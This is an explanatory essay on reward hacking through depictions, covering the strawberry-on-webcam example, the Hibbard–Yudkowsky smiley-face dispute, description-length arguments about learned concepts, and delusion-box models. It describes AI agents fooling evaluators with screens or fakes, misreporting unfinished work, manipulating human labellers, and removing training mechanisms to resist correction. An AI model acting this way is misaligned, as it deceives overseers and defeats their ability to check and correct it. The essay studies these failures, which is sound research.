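# When objectives can be met by depictions rather than the things depicted

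## How a picture, a word or a report can satisfy an objective

People usually check whether a machine has met an objective by using a representation of what they want, such as a camera image, a program's evaluation of that image, or a written report. The check can therefore succeed even when the thing itself is missing. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives the example of an AI that must put a strawberry on the pedestal in front of its webcam. A human would buy one at the supermarket and put it there.

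Suppose the AI instead stands a screen on the pedestal, close to the lens, and displays a sharp photograph of a strawberry. The webcam image now contains a red shape with seeds and a green stem, and a program that inspects only that image will return the same answer as it would for the fruit. Yudkowsky's own version has a glove on the monitor. His companion note, *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), attributes the problem to the goal the AI has learned. The person wants a strawberry to cause the pixels, but the AI may have learned a goal about the pixels themselves, which a picture in front of the webcam fully satisfies.

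### From the target to the score

Several steps lie between the strawberry and whatever number tells the AI how well it did:

strawberry on the pedestal → light reaching the lens → webcam image → verdict → score

The strawberry on the pedestal is the target, meaning the state of the world that the person setting the objective wants. A sensor records its appearance. An evaluator, which may be a person, a program or a learned model, decides from the recording whether the AI has met the objective, and the verdict becomes a score. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the person has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the AI receives.

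A depiction is anything that represents the target without being it. It enters the chain somewhere after the target, and every part from there on can still work as designed. Everitt and colleagues make this point about a picture in front of a camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the world as a whole is unchanged, but the image now relates differently to the part of the world that the task is about.

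The screen on the pedestal is a picture that supplies the appearance directly. Real objects can also create a false appearance when seen from the right angle. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball. The claw instead hovered in front of the ball, which fooled the human observer into thinking it had grasped it.

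A replica takes the target's place. A plastic strawberry on the pedestal still looks right from a second camera. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of whether robotic agents hold back when they lack the information to act, includes an example in which the agent grabs a toy apple and hands it over, although it cannot identify the real one. The benchmark classifies 90 cases as this kind of lookalike substitution. Here the agent itself accepted the replica, before any outside check was involved.

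A word or symbol can satisfy an objective without resembling the thing it stands for. A card with "strawberry" printed on it can pass as a strawberry if the evaluator is a model that has learned to connect written words with things and bases its answer on the writing. Researchers call this a typographic attack when someone places the words in the scene to fool the model.

A report that a job is done can satisfy an evaluator who doesn't check the work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to AI agents, includes one user's account of a change across 15 files. The agent reported that the work was complete, but the user later discovered that one file had not changed, because the agent had defined a function and never called it.

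Which depictions satisfy an objective depends on what the evaluator examines. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* proposes identifying a strawberry as the common cause of observations that include its shape, red color, green stem, seeds and flavor. A photograph supplies the first four, at least from the front, and a plastic copy supplies them from every side. Neither has the flavor, and the printed card has none of the five.

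### The programs that do the judging

The evaluator is often a program that learned its job from examples. The simplest kind is a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a category, usually with a number for how strongly the pixels indicate it. Developers can train it to recognize strawberries without writing a rule for what one looks like. They collect many images, label each with the answer they want, and gradually adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels.

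In Yudkowsky's setup, one person places objects in front of a webcam while a second person watches and presses a button when they see what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. The button press is the label, the answer attached to what the webcam shows. It records what the second person believed, which is one reason labels may not determine what the AI ends up aiming for.

A classifier only answers questions. Reinforcement learning is a way to train a system that acts. The system, or agent, tries things and receives a number called a reward, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, give the standard statement of the aim, which is to find the policy with the highest value of

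V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over what happens when the agent follows the policy, and γ is a discount factor, at least zero and less than one, that makes later rewards count for less. The formula includes only rewards, not whether there is a strawberry. Suppose the agent gets a single reward of 1 when the check passes, and γ is 0.99. Fetching a real strawberry takes 50 steps and earns a discounted reward of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. Switching on a screen takes 10 steps and earns about 0.90. If the check accepts both, training favors switching on the screen.

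In robotics, Lee and colleagues write, those rewards have typically come from people labeling attempts by hand, or from engineers tuning a brittle hand-written formula through trial and error. A reward model, which is a learned model whose score is used to train another model, replaces this manual work. Theirs starts from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Given the video of a whole attempt and the instruction, it returns a progress score from 1 to 5.

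Training such a model requires examples of failure as well as success, but existing collections of robot video contain mostly successes. Lee and colleagues created failure examples by pairing video of a successful attempt with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video off before the end. They also tested 22 vision-language models as judges of about 2,800 robot attempts, and none excelled across all the tasks.

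Errors in a reward model matter more than errors in a classifier that someone consults, because training searches for whatever scores well. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent was trained on a nut-assembly task using a vision-language model to provide the reward, and the model often labelled the task successful too early. The agent collected increasing reward but never completed the assembly. The reward clearly did not track task completion, though a rising reward alone does not show whether a depiction was responsible.

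### Which cases count

Reward hacking is the general name for getting a high score in a way that does not achieve what the designers meant the score to measure. Depictions account for only part of it. A case counts as the failure at issue when it meets three conditions:

1. The item represents the target.
2. The evaluator accepts it as the target.
3. The evaluator's principal, meaning the person on whose behalf it judges, would withdraw the verdict on learning what the item was.

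The third condition is based on *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper's example is an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond, while people judge its plans by what a camera will show. The AI might plan to replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would look fine. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is concerned with facts that the camera misses but that "would change our evaluation" of the outcome.

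Without this condition, the test would include far too many cases. Every webcam image is a picture, even one of a real strawberry, and nobody takes back a verdict on learning that the image showed real fruit. A shopkeeper who wants something red for a window display may be happy with a plastic strawberry.

The first condition decides most cases, and a rough way to apply it is to ask what the item is *of*. The photograph on the screen is of a strawberry, and the agent's message is an account of 15 updated files. The boat in Rogero's survey doesn't meet the condition, because it sped in circles collecting power-ups in a virtual race it should have completed, and going in circles doesn't depict a finished race. The power-ups were a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, and training pushed that proxy too far.

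OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a reward used to train its models for a "Nerdy" personality unintentionally favored metaphors about creatures. A response could therefore earn more reward for mentioning a goblin, even if the mention didn't make the answer better. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. A later analysis found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

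Adversarial noise also fails the first condition, because it doesn't depict anything. For example, a faint computed speckle laid over a photograph of a bus can make a classifier label the photograph "strawberry".

Overwriting the score is different because it bypasses the judgment altogether. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds a small robot with legs to run over and press the labeling button. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with the reward function itself as a separate problem from interference with its input. One of their examples of the former is a real experiment in which experimenters put an electrode into the pleasure center of rats' brains. Nothing in the setup imitated food, but the rats kept pressing the button that delivered the stimulation and forgot to eat and sleep.

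Input tampering changes the reward function's inputs but leaves the function itself intact. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and colleagues, a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving. Here a report satisfies the objective, since a position reading is a report of where the car is. The same can happen with the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

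Lookalikes are the hardest cases to classify. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that could score an attempt on the upper drawer just as highly. The evaluator accepts the wrong thing, and the principal would certainly withdraw the verdict. But the case fails the first condition, because an open upper drawer does not represent an open middle one. A toy apple meets that condition because somebody made it to look like an apple. The distinction is small, and one could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

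### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Arguments and formal models can show that a depiction could pass a given check. Christiano and colleagues openly require little of a counterexample. They assume that the AI reasons about the world in one particular way, and observe that this assumption is neither contradictory nor physically impossible. If a training method fails under that assumption, they consider it inadequate, however unlikely the assumption may be. This standard is sensible for anyone who wants a method that works in the worst case, but it gives no estimate of how likely the failure is.

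An experiment with the right control can show cause. The drawer study is a good example, even though its failure involves no depiction. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a single starting policy in simulation with two different rewards, keeping everything else the same. Some runs took their reward from Robometer, a model that scores camera frames, and others from the simulator's own measure of whether the task was complete, which images cannot affect.

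Before training, 14.1% of attempts were wrong-drawer failures. Robometer training raised that rate by 10.9 percentage points. Training on the simulator's measure raised it by 1.6 points, well within the margin of error, so the extra failures came from the reward model. Success at the real task rose under both rewards, by 10.2 and 13.9 points, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measure. More experiments are needed to show how far this result extends to other tasks and reward models.

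Some reports of this happening outside controlled studies are thin. A comment on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relays a conversation with the roboticist Chelsea Finn about a robot that had learned to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to produce a scene it would recognize that way. The robot placed the block where it looked to its cameras as if it were in the slot, though it was far away. The story is second-hand, and the commenter was unsure of the details of the task.

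Larger collections have a different weakness. *Babysitting AI Agents* counts 679 cases in which an agent misrepresented the actions it had performed, 10.3% of its sample. Because the sample includes only problems that people noticed and wrote about, that percentage is not a failure rate for delegated work. For example, a user who never opens the file that an agent failed to update would not know to post about it.

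## Arguments that labelled examples do not rule out pictures

A machine trained on many labeled examples, with real strawberries marked as right and everything else marked as wrong, may still accept a photograph of a strawberry. There are two main arguments for this. The first came out of a long dispute about smiling faces and concerns things that are missing from the training examples. The second concerns the labels, which record what an observer believed.

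### The smiley-face dispute

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed making very intelligent machines safe by giving them emotions instead of rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He wrote that rules are always ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Under his proposal, engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more complex machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy.

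The target in this plan is human happiness, and the evaluator is the trained recognizer. Hibbard warned that reducing the machine's values to a single number, such as average happiness, might reward it for causing the deaths of unhappy people, but he didn't discuss imitation people.

Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the recognizer. He added that the system would seem to work as long as the machine was physically unable to make them. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day with a claim about what intelligence is. He argued that a baby first loves its mother for simple things like warmth and milk, and later attaches those values to a rich model of her as a person. An intelligent machine would likewise come to connect happiness with family life, freedom, friends and so on. Hibbard wrote that he loved the sound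 of happiness in his wife's voice, and that his model of the world never suggested replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

By 2006, the example had changed from mannequins to pictures. Yudkowsky was drafting a book chapter that used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a network trained on human faces would put a tiny smiley face in the same category as a smiling person, and whether a superintelligence running on such a network would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". Hibbard (2006) replied in *Reply to AIRisk* that these assumptions were contradictory, because the imagined AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't distinguish a smiley face from a human face. In an email of June 5, 2006, he argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, engineers could also build recognition that was more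 accurate than any human's and would "certainly not be fooled".

Hibbard also objected that his critic was attacking an old idea. In 2004 he had replaced the fixed recognizer with one that keeps learning what happiness is, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognizes.

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard acknowledged a different error in his plan, which was that the AI would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people so that they were easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face claim, and considered it moot now that he had admitted what he saw as the real mistake. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) conflates the two. It describes Hibbard's machine producing cheap animatronics that mimic happiness, and adds in a footnote that Hibbard has acknowledged "this flaw", although he conceded nothing about imitations in the 2012 note. Hibbard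 later replaced the proposal with utility functions that an agent computes from its own learned model of the world.

### Two concepts that fit the same examples

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* gives the fullest answer to Hibbard. It imagines an AI trained on a small set of examples, with three smiles as positives and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negatives. The AI later becomes superintelligent and encounters new things, including molecular smiley faces. At least two concepts fit all the training examples, namely people who are smiling and anything shaped like a smile.

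| Item | Training label | "Person smiling" | "Smile shape" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three human smiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | No | No | No |
| A new human smile | None | Yes | Yes |
| New frowns and cats, galaxies, nanofactories | None | No | No |
| Molecular smiley faces | None | No | Yes |

The two concepts differ only in the last row, which has no training label. Adding a million more human smiles wouldn't help, because both concepts include those too. Hibbard wrote that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human faces. He was surely right, but someone has to include smiley faces in the training set and label them as negative. The later HappyFaces benchmark tests image classifiers on this kind of ambiguity.

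Yudkowsky also counts the possible concepts. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept assigns "yes" or "no" to each image, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labeled image eliminates half of the remaining concepts. After N different labeled images, 2^(2^65,536 − N) concepts remain, and exactly half of them assign "yes" to any particular image outside the training set. The labels alone therefore give no information about the label of a new image. How the AI classifies it comes from the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to settle on some concepts rather than others.

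This count shows that good performance on new cases depends on a classifier's inductive biases and on the new cases resembling the old ones. It does not predict how well a classifier will perform. The same arithmetic applies to a new photograph of a cat, and trained classifiers handle those very well because their inductive biases suit ordinary photographs.

Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story he could never trace to its source. Researchers supposedly trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. This is an ordinary proxy failure, since a cloudy sky doesn't represent a tank, but it shows that a test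 on held-out examples can mislead when they share an accidental pattern with the training examples. In a later version of the smiley-face story, published in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015), the AI starts by making existing people smile, and this early success looks like experimental confirmation of the method.

Programmers could add smiley faces to the training set as negative examples, but Yudkowsky argues in an email of June 6, 2006 that the relevant correction might never come up. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody has a reason to punish it for making them. Once it can, a vast number of tiny smiles far outweighs the programmers' frowns. Soares thinks it entirely plausible that someone would forget to include animatronics because their lack of value seems too obvious to mention. He suggests that a system should notice what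 its examples leave open and ask about it, but this is hard to get right. The system might ask about wind patterns and elevation for the first two weeks, and ask whether brains matter only after the programmers have lost interest.

Another reason no list of negative examples is obviously complete is that whether a picture of a smile counts as a smile depends on the purpose of the sorting, which the pixels don't contain. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. He calls "smile", in the sense Hibbard needs, an unnatural category because its boundary depends on a great many human values.

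Soares explains why an AI would look for the disputed cases by considering three properties of human-shaped objects that appear happy: how many there are, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. In nearly all human experience, such objects have been people about two meters tall, who matter morally. An objective that depends only on the number doesn't constrain the other two properties, and the number is highest when the objects are small. A doll two millimeters tall has a billionth of the volume of a similarly shaped person two meters tall, so the same amount of matter makes a billion times as many dolls. An AI that maximizes the number therefore has an enormous incentive to find out whether dolls count toward its objective.

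Excluding the dolls from the concept would solve only part of the problem. According to Yudkowsky, even if the concept covered exactly the human smiles Hibbard had in mind, a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. That failure comes from using smiles as a proxy for happiness.

### Recognizing a picture and caring that it is one

Hibbard's phrase about not being fooled suggests that the AI would make an error of perception. In an email of June 12, 2006, Yudkowsky argues that no such error is needed. A program can trivially tell two images apart by comparing them pixel by pixel. A superintelligence could certainly distinguish a smiley face from a smiling person, but the problem is that it could still count both as successes.

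In his answer of June 15, Hibbard accepted that "classify" was a better word than "recognize". He then made what is probably his best argument, which is that people rely on broad agreement about classifications to know what others mean, and that an AI reinforced for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. He added that people clearly agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

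This addresses the empty row in the table, because people can say what they think of dolls and drawings as soon as the subject comes up. But their agreement also has to reach the AI through some evaluator. Yudkowsky had already suggested that tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could supply the approval, which is the same problem as the smiley face, with a recording of assent instead of a picture of a face.

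An AI could also know what people mean without aiming at it. Soares points out that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, yet they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. An AI might similarly know that its designers wanted living, happy people and still pursue whatever its recognizer accepts. Yudkowsky argues that "The AI *is* the code", so it shouldn't be imagined as a reader who can hand the code back if it seems wrong.

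Separating these abilities mostly removes the contradiction that Hibbard saw. In his 2001 design, the recognizer is a relatively simple machine that stays fixed while the system around it becomes superintelligent. The system could know exactly what a smiley face is and what its designers would think of it, but its reward would still come from the recognizer.

### Loosemore's objection

Eight years later, Loosemore (2014) defended Hibbard's charge of contradiction at much greater length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He attacks a family of scenarios in which an AI meant to be friendly does something monstrous, including one about smiles that he calls the "Smiley Tiling Berserker". He asks how an AI could be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet so unsophisticated that it treats smiley faces as evidence of maximal human happiness.

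Loosemore first suggests adding code that checks the AI's motivation against what its programmers say they intended. Before filling the galaxy with anything, the AI would ask them, and they would say no. Yudkowsky had called this "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI might best maximize its programmers' satisfaction with the code by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this warning odd, because an AI that must check before it acts must also check before it rewires anyone, even if rewiring would be more efficient.

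He thinks the scenarios seem plausible because people assume a design that he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a system stores its knowledge as explicit statements, reasons from them by fixed rules and chooses actions that maximize expected utility. The assumption brings with it what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which holds that once the system has reached a conclusion, no context or contrary evidence can make it treat its own reasoning as possibly mistaken.

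Yet a superintelligence would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that limited resources force it to cut its searches short. Loosemore argues that it can't coherently accept all this and also treat its plan for human happiness as beyond doubt. The scenario works only if the AI answers "I don't care" when its programmers tell it that the plan is the result of a design error. He insists that he isn't assuming machines share human values, only holding them to ordinary standards of consistency.

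Loosemore proposes an alternative he calls swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. The system's motivation would work the same way, so no single written goal could go catastrophically wrong. He counts about seven billion people as working examples of this design, and says there is no logical AI with general ability near the human level. He also predicts that a badly designed logical AI would notice its own inconsistency and rebuild itself as the safer kind.

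The objection works well against an AI whose goal is an estimate of something else. If the AI's objective is to do what its programmers want, and smiley faces are its current guess at what that is, then their protests are evidence against the guess and ignoring them would be irrational. But in Hibbard's 2001 design, the AI's reinforcement depends on a number the recognizer produces, not on a guess about what the programmers want. The AI could fully understand its own fallibility and its programmers' wishes without that number changing. It could answer "I don't care" without contradicting itself, because a goal can't be false the way a conclusion can.

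The prediction about self-repair has the same weakness, since an AI would rebuild itself only if its existing goals gave it a reason to. Soares describes a case where those goals give it a reason to prevent correction instead. If a system rates animatronics highly and expects further training to lower that rating, it may rate removing the training mechanism above leaving it in place.

The problem also doesn't seem to be confined to logical machines. The original smiley-face example used a trained neural network, which is closer to swarm relaxation than to logic. In the drawer experiment by Luo and colleagues, which involved no written goal, a learned reward model made a robot policy more likely to open the wrong drawer.

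Loosemore's checking code is still a good idea, provided someone builds it and makes the AI's actions depend on it. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* presents a similar approach as promising, in which people tell an AI what they want by pointing to the AI's own representations of it. The AI's intelligence would then help define the goal.

### Language models draw the distinction when asked

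Modern language models are the best evidence for Hibbard's side. When asked whether filling the galaxy with molecular smiley faces would make people happy, they answer no and give sensible reasons. Nobody had to list dolls, statues and emoticons for them to do this. They learned from an enormous amount of text in which people talk about pictures and the things in them. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that, because current AIs are trained on so much human content, they must understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty at a very early stage.

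In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky ridiculed the hope that a network could learn a usable classifier of the good from a few good and bad examples. A few examples are indeed not enough, but learning from text has captured complicated human categories far better than the essay would lead one to expect, which counts against part of it. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* addresses the debate over whether GPT-4's good behavior should change the views of Yudkowsky, Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about how hard it is to align an AI's values. It explicitly does not accuse them of having thought that AIs wouldn't understand human values.

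The usual reply is that answering an ordinary question well is a test on a typical input, whereas an objective has to be correct for the input that scores highest. For example, a generator trained on photographs of faces produces convincing faces because it draws from the range of faces in its training data. Someone who searches for the image that a face classifier scores highest may end up with something that nobody would call a face, even if the classifier is excellent on photographs.

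The more bad plans a system tries, the more likely an evaluator is to accept one. Suppose an evaluator wrongly accepts one bad plan in 10,000, and its errors are independent. If a system tries 10,000 bad plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. The system still has to choose that plan over an honest one, but fakes often take fewer resources.

Defenders of the optimistic view reply, fairly, that an AI doesn't need to search this way. It can propose plans that resemble what people normally do, much as the image generator produces ordinary faces, and then use the evaluator to choose among them. It would rarely come across the strange plans that fool the evaluator, but it would also rarely find a good plan that no one had thought of, which is a large part of what people hope to get from a superintelligence. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about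 how much of this restriction is acceptable.

The smiley-face question is also unusually easy in one respect, because the words "smiley faces" identify the subject as a picture. An evaluator that gets a webcam image of a well-placed screen has to detect the screen from the pixels alone.

### When the labels come from an observer

In the smiley-face argument, the training labels fit both concepts equally well. The argument in "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger" is more troubling, because there the labels can favor the wrong concept. Each label in the strawberry setup is an observer's button press, which Yudkowsky places at the end of a causal chain that runs roughly as follows:

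strawberry farm → strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → observer sees it → observer classifies it → button press

A concept that refers to a late step in the chain automatically reflects the earlier steps, since strawberries do cause the observer to press, but a concept that refers only to strawberries can't reflect anything that happens later.

Suppose the observer slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries explains that label. A learner whose only goal is to predict presses does better if it learns that they are more likely when there is a banana peel on the floor. Or suppose the observer mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one and presses the button. "Whatever makes the observer press" correctly predicts this press, while "strawberry" does not.

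Experiments make the problem worse. An AI that is unsure which concept is correct could put a realistic plastic strawberry on the pedestal. The observer would press the button, which would support the observer concept. The AI could also press the button itself when nothing looks like a strawberry. It would then get evidence that only the press matters, not the observer's beliefs. A second observer who can overrule the first doesn't necessarily help, because the AI can model and manipulate that person too.

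### What it costs to list the exceptions

The observer concept predicts better but is more complicated, and learning methods often favor simpler concepts. One standard way to balance accuracy and simplicity is to compare description lengths. The learner adds the bits needed to state a concept to the bits needed to list the labels it gets wrong, and prefers the concept with the smaller total.

Take 1,000 objects that made the observer press the button, of which 995 were strawberries and five were plastic fakes. The strawberry concept has to list the five exceptions. There are about 8.25 × 10¹² ways to choose five objects out of 1,000, so the list costs

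log₂ C(1000, 5) ≈ 43 bits

This leaves out the few bits needed to say how many exceptions there are. The observer concept has no exceptions, but it has to include something about how the observer reacts. If S is the length of the strawberry concept and d is the extra length of the observer concept, the totals are:

- strawberry: S + 43
- observer: S + d

The observer concept is therefore shorter only if d is less than 43 bits, or under six characters of ordinary computer text. With 50 fakes among the 1,000, the list takes about 282 bits, or 35 characters. A description of human vision and judgment from scratch would be much longer than either. With these numbers, a learner that starts with no knowledge of people should learn the concept of strawberries, even though some of its labels are wrong.

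The result can change if the learner already has a model of the observer for other reasons, since it then needs only to refer to that model. Picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits. If d is 20, three fakes are enough to favour the observer concept, because listing them takes 27 bits, but two are not, because listing them takes only 19. This fits Yudkowsky's worry that the problem could appear late. An AI might learn about strawberries properly while it knows little about people, and the observer concept might become the better fit only after the AI understands people.

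More data also favors the observer. If a constant fraction p of n positive labels are fakes, the list costs approximately

n × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

If five in every 1,000 positive examples are fakes, recording which ones are fake takes about 0.045 bits per positive example. The total grows with the number of examples, while d, the number of extra bits needed to specify the observer concept, stays the same. Even if d is 10,000 bits, the observer concept gives a shorter total description after about 220,000 positives. With unlimited data it always does eventually. For any finite training set, the outcome depends on the error rate and on d, which nobody has measured for a realistic learner.

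The other large assumption in Yudkowsky's argument is that the learner seeks only predictive accuracy and understands the world well enough to model the later steps. If a concept's length didn't count, a single predictable mistake by the observer would be enough to make the observer concept the better one by this criterion. But designers can choose a different criterion. Yudkowsky considers requiring a simple, direct relation between the object and the label, or capping the complexity of the concept once the AI has learned about strawberries. He worries that the AI could still learn some very complicated "property of the object" that amounts to a prediction of how the observer will react. He doesn't think the problem is impossible, though, and proposes testing solutions on a toy model in which a simulated observer makes regular mistakes and the AI can press the button.

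The observer concept has an advantage only on labels where the observer's mistakes are predictable. If the observer's finger slips at random, with no banana peel or other warning that the AI could detect, the AI has to list those labels as exceptions under the observer concept too.

A third concept, "anything that looks like a strawberry to the webcam", may be the most likely to cause trouble in practice. It covers all 1,000 positives, including the five fakes, and it could easily be shorter than "strawberry" because it leaves out everything beneath the surface. An AI that learned this concept would accept a photograph without knowing that the observer exists.

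Careful labelling can help against this argument. Suppose the training set also has 1,000 negatives, including 50 fakes that looked right on the webcam but that the observer caught by picking them up. The appearance concept now needs those 50 listed as exceptions, which takes 282 bits, while the strawberry concept still needs only its five. The observer concept needs none, because the observer didn't press the button for the fakes she caught.

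## Formal models of agents and sensors that can be fooled

The arguments about smiley faces and strawberries concern what a machine learns from its examples. A second body of work takes the goal as given, models the agent and its sensors mathematically, and calculates which action scores highest. These models can show what goal and beliefs an agent must have to prefer a false observation to a true one.

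### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study an idealized agent that sends an action to the world at each step and gets an observation back. Between the two they place a delusion box, which is a function

d: O → O

where O is the set of possible observations. The world produces an observation oᵉ, the box converts it into o = d(oᵉ), and the agent receives only o. The agent controls d, because each of its actions has two parts: an ordinary action that affects the world, and a program for the box to run. The box starts with a program that passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace this with one that outputs a strawberry on a pedestal, whatever the camera recorded.

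The box represents any control an agent has over what reaches its sensors. Ring and Orseau consider such control likely, since an agent in the real world can usually alter its immediate surroundings. A screen in front of a webcam is a simple physical example.

The first case is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose observation includes a reward between 0 and 1. The agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, but it may not be sure that the box exists, and trying to use a nonexistent box could earn nothing. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) restates Ring and Orseau's comparison using P, the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r, the average reward it expects if the box exists but the agent doesn't use it.

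An agent that uses the box gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't:

value of using the box ≥ P

An agent that leaves the box alone gets r if the box exists. If the box doesn't exist, it can get at most 1:

value of not using the box ≤ rP + (1 − P)

Using the box is certain to be better once the first bound exceeds the second:

P > rP + 1 − P
P(2 − r) > 1
P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.6 from honest work will therefore switch to the box by the time P passes 0.71. If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is 0.91. The threshold is always below 1 if honest work earns less than a perfect score, and Hibbard notes that the agent can bring P as close to 1 as it needs to by exploring.

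Both bounds favor honest work because they assume that an agent loses all its reward if it tries a box that doesn't exist, and that honest work earns the maximum reward in a world without a box. If honest work earns 0.6 in either world, the threshold drops to 0.6. If the agent loses no reward by trying the box, any chance that the box exists is enough to justify trying it.

A constant reward of 1 doesn't depict anything, though. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes the reinforcement-learning case as a precise analogy to the rats that pressed a button to stimulate their own brains, which makes it closer to overwriting the score than to fooling a judge. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is a better model of the strawberry problem. Instead of receiving a reward signal, it gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet a goal condition,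 such as "the camera image shows a strawberry on the pedestal". The delusion box can supply the required images directly.

This agent also prefers to finish early, because each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose the box needs k steps to produce observations that satisfy the goal, and the honest route takes l steps. Then using the box is better if

P × 2⁻ᵏ > 2⁻ˡ, or P > 2ᵏ⁻ˡ

In the earlier example, displaying a strawberry took 10 steps and fetching one took 50. The threshold is then 2⁻⁴⁰, so the agent would try the box even if it thought the box had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing. The threshold is this low because the discount is steep. With the earlier discount factor of 0.99 per step, it would be 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. Under both discounts, a fake has an advantage whenever it is quicker than the real thing.

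Ring and Orseau's third agent gets utility from correctly predicting its next observation. It programs the box to output predictable observations, which hide the complicated world.

The reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to change only its reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, but the other two must replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer observe the real environment. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can rewrite the agent's code. There, the reinforcement-learning agent behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival, because only losing its code could end its supply of perfect rewards. The goal-seeking agent needs information about threats but has to block its sensors to satisfy its goal. It might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

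These results are statements supported by arguments, with proofs only where possible. The agents are also idealized. They weigh every possible future exactly, which no real program can do, and they have already explored enough to suspect that the box exists. A trained system might never come across its equivalent of the box, but the model shows that it would have something to gain if it did.

### Why an agent that seeks knowledge leaves the box alone

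Ring and Orseau's fourth agent is an exception. It tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and its utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where h is the history of its actions and observations, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the worlds consistent with that history. Utility rises as the agent eliminates worlds.

Suppose the agent starts with 16 equally likely candidate worlds, all of which contain a delusion box. If it programs the box to show a strawberry, it will see a strawberry in every one of them, so it eliminates none and ρ(h) stays at 1. If it instead looks at the real world and sees something that rules out half of the candidate worlds, ρ(h) falls to 1/2. Four such observations can reduce ρ(h) to 1/16, leaving one world.

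They claim that the optimal version of this agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It might still try the box occasionally to learn how it works. They expect a version that has to learn about its environment to behave similarly, and conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence.

Hibbard objects that this is a very specialized goal, and that people will want agents that do many other things. Such an agent would be hard to use for fetching strawberries, for example.

 

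*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau) describes the same kind of agent, which needs no teacher because its goal is to explore its world. This independence is a drawback for anyone who wants to give the agent a task.

### Utility computed over a model of the world

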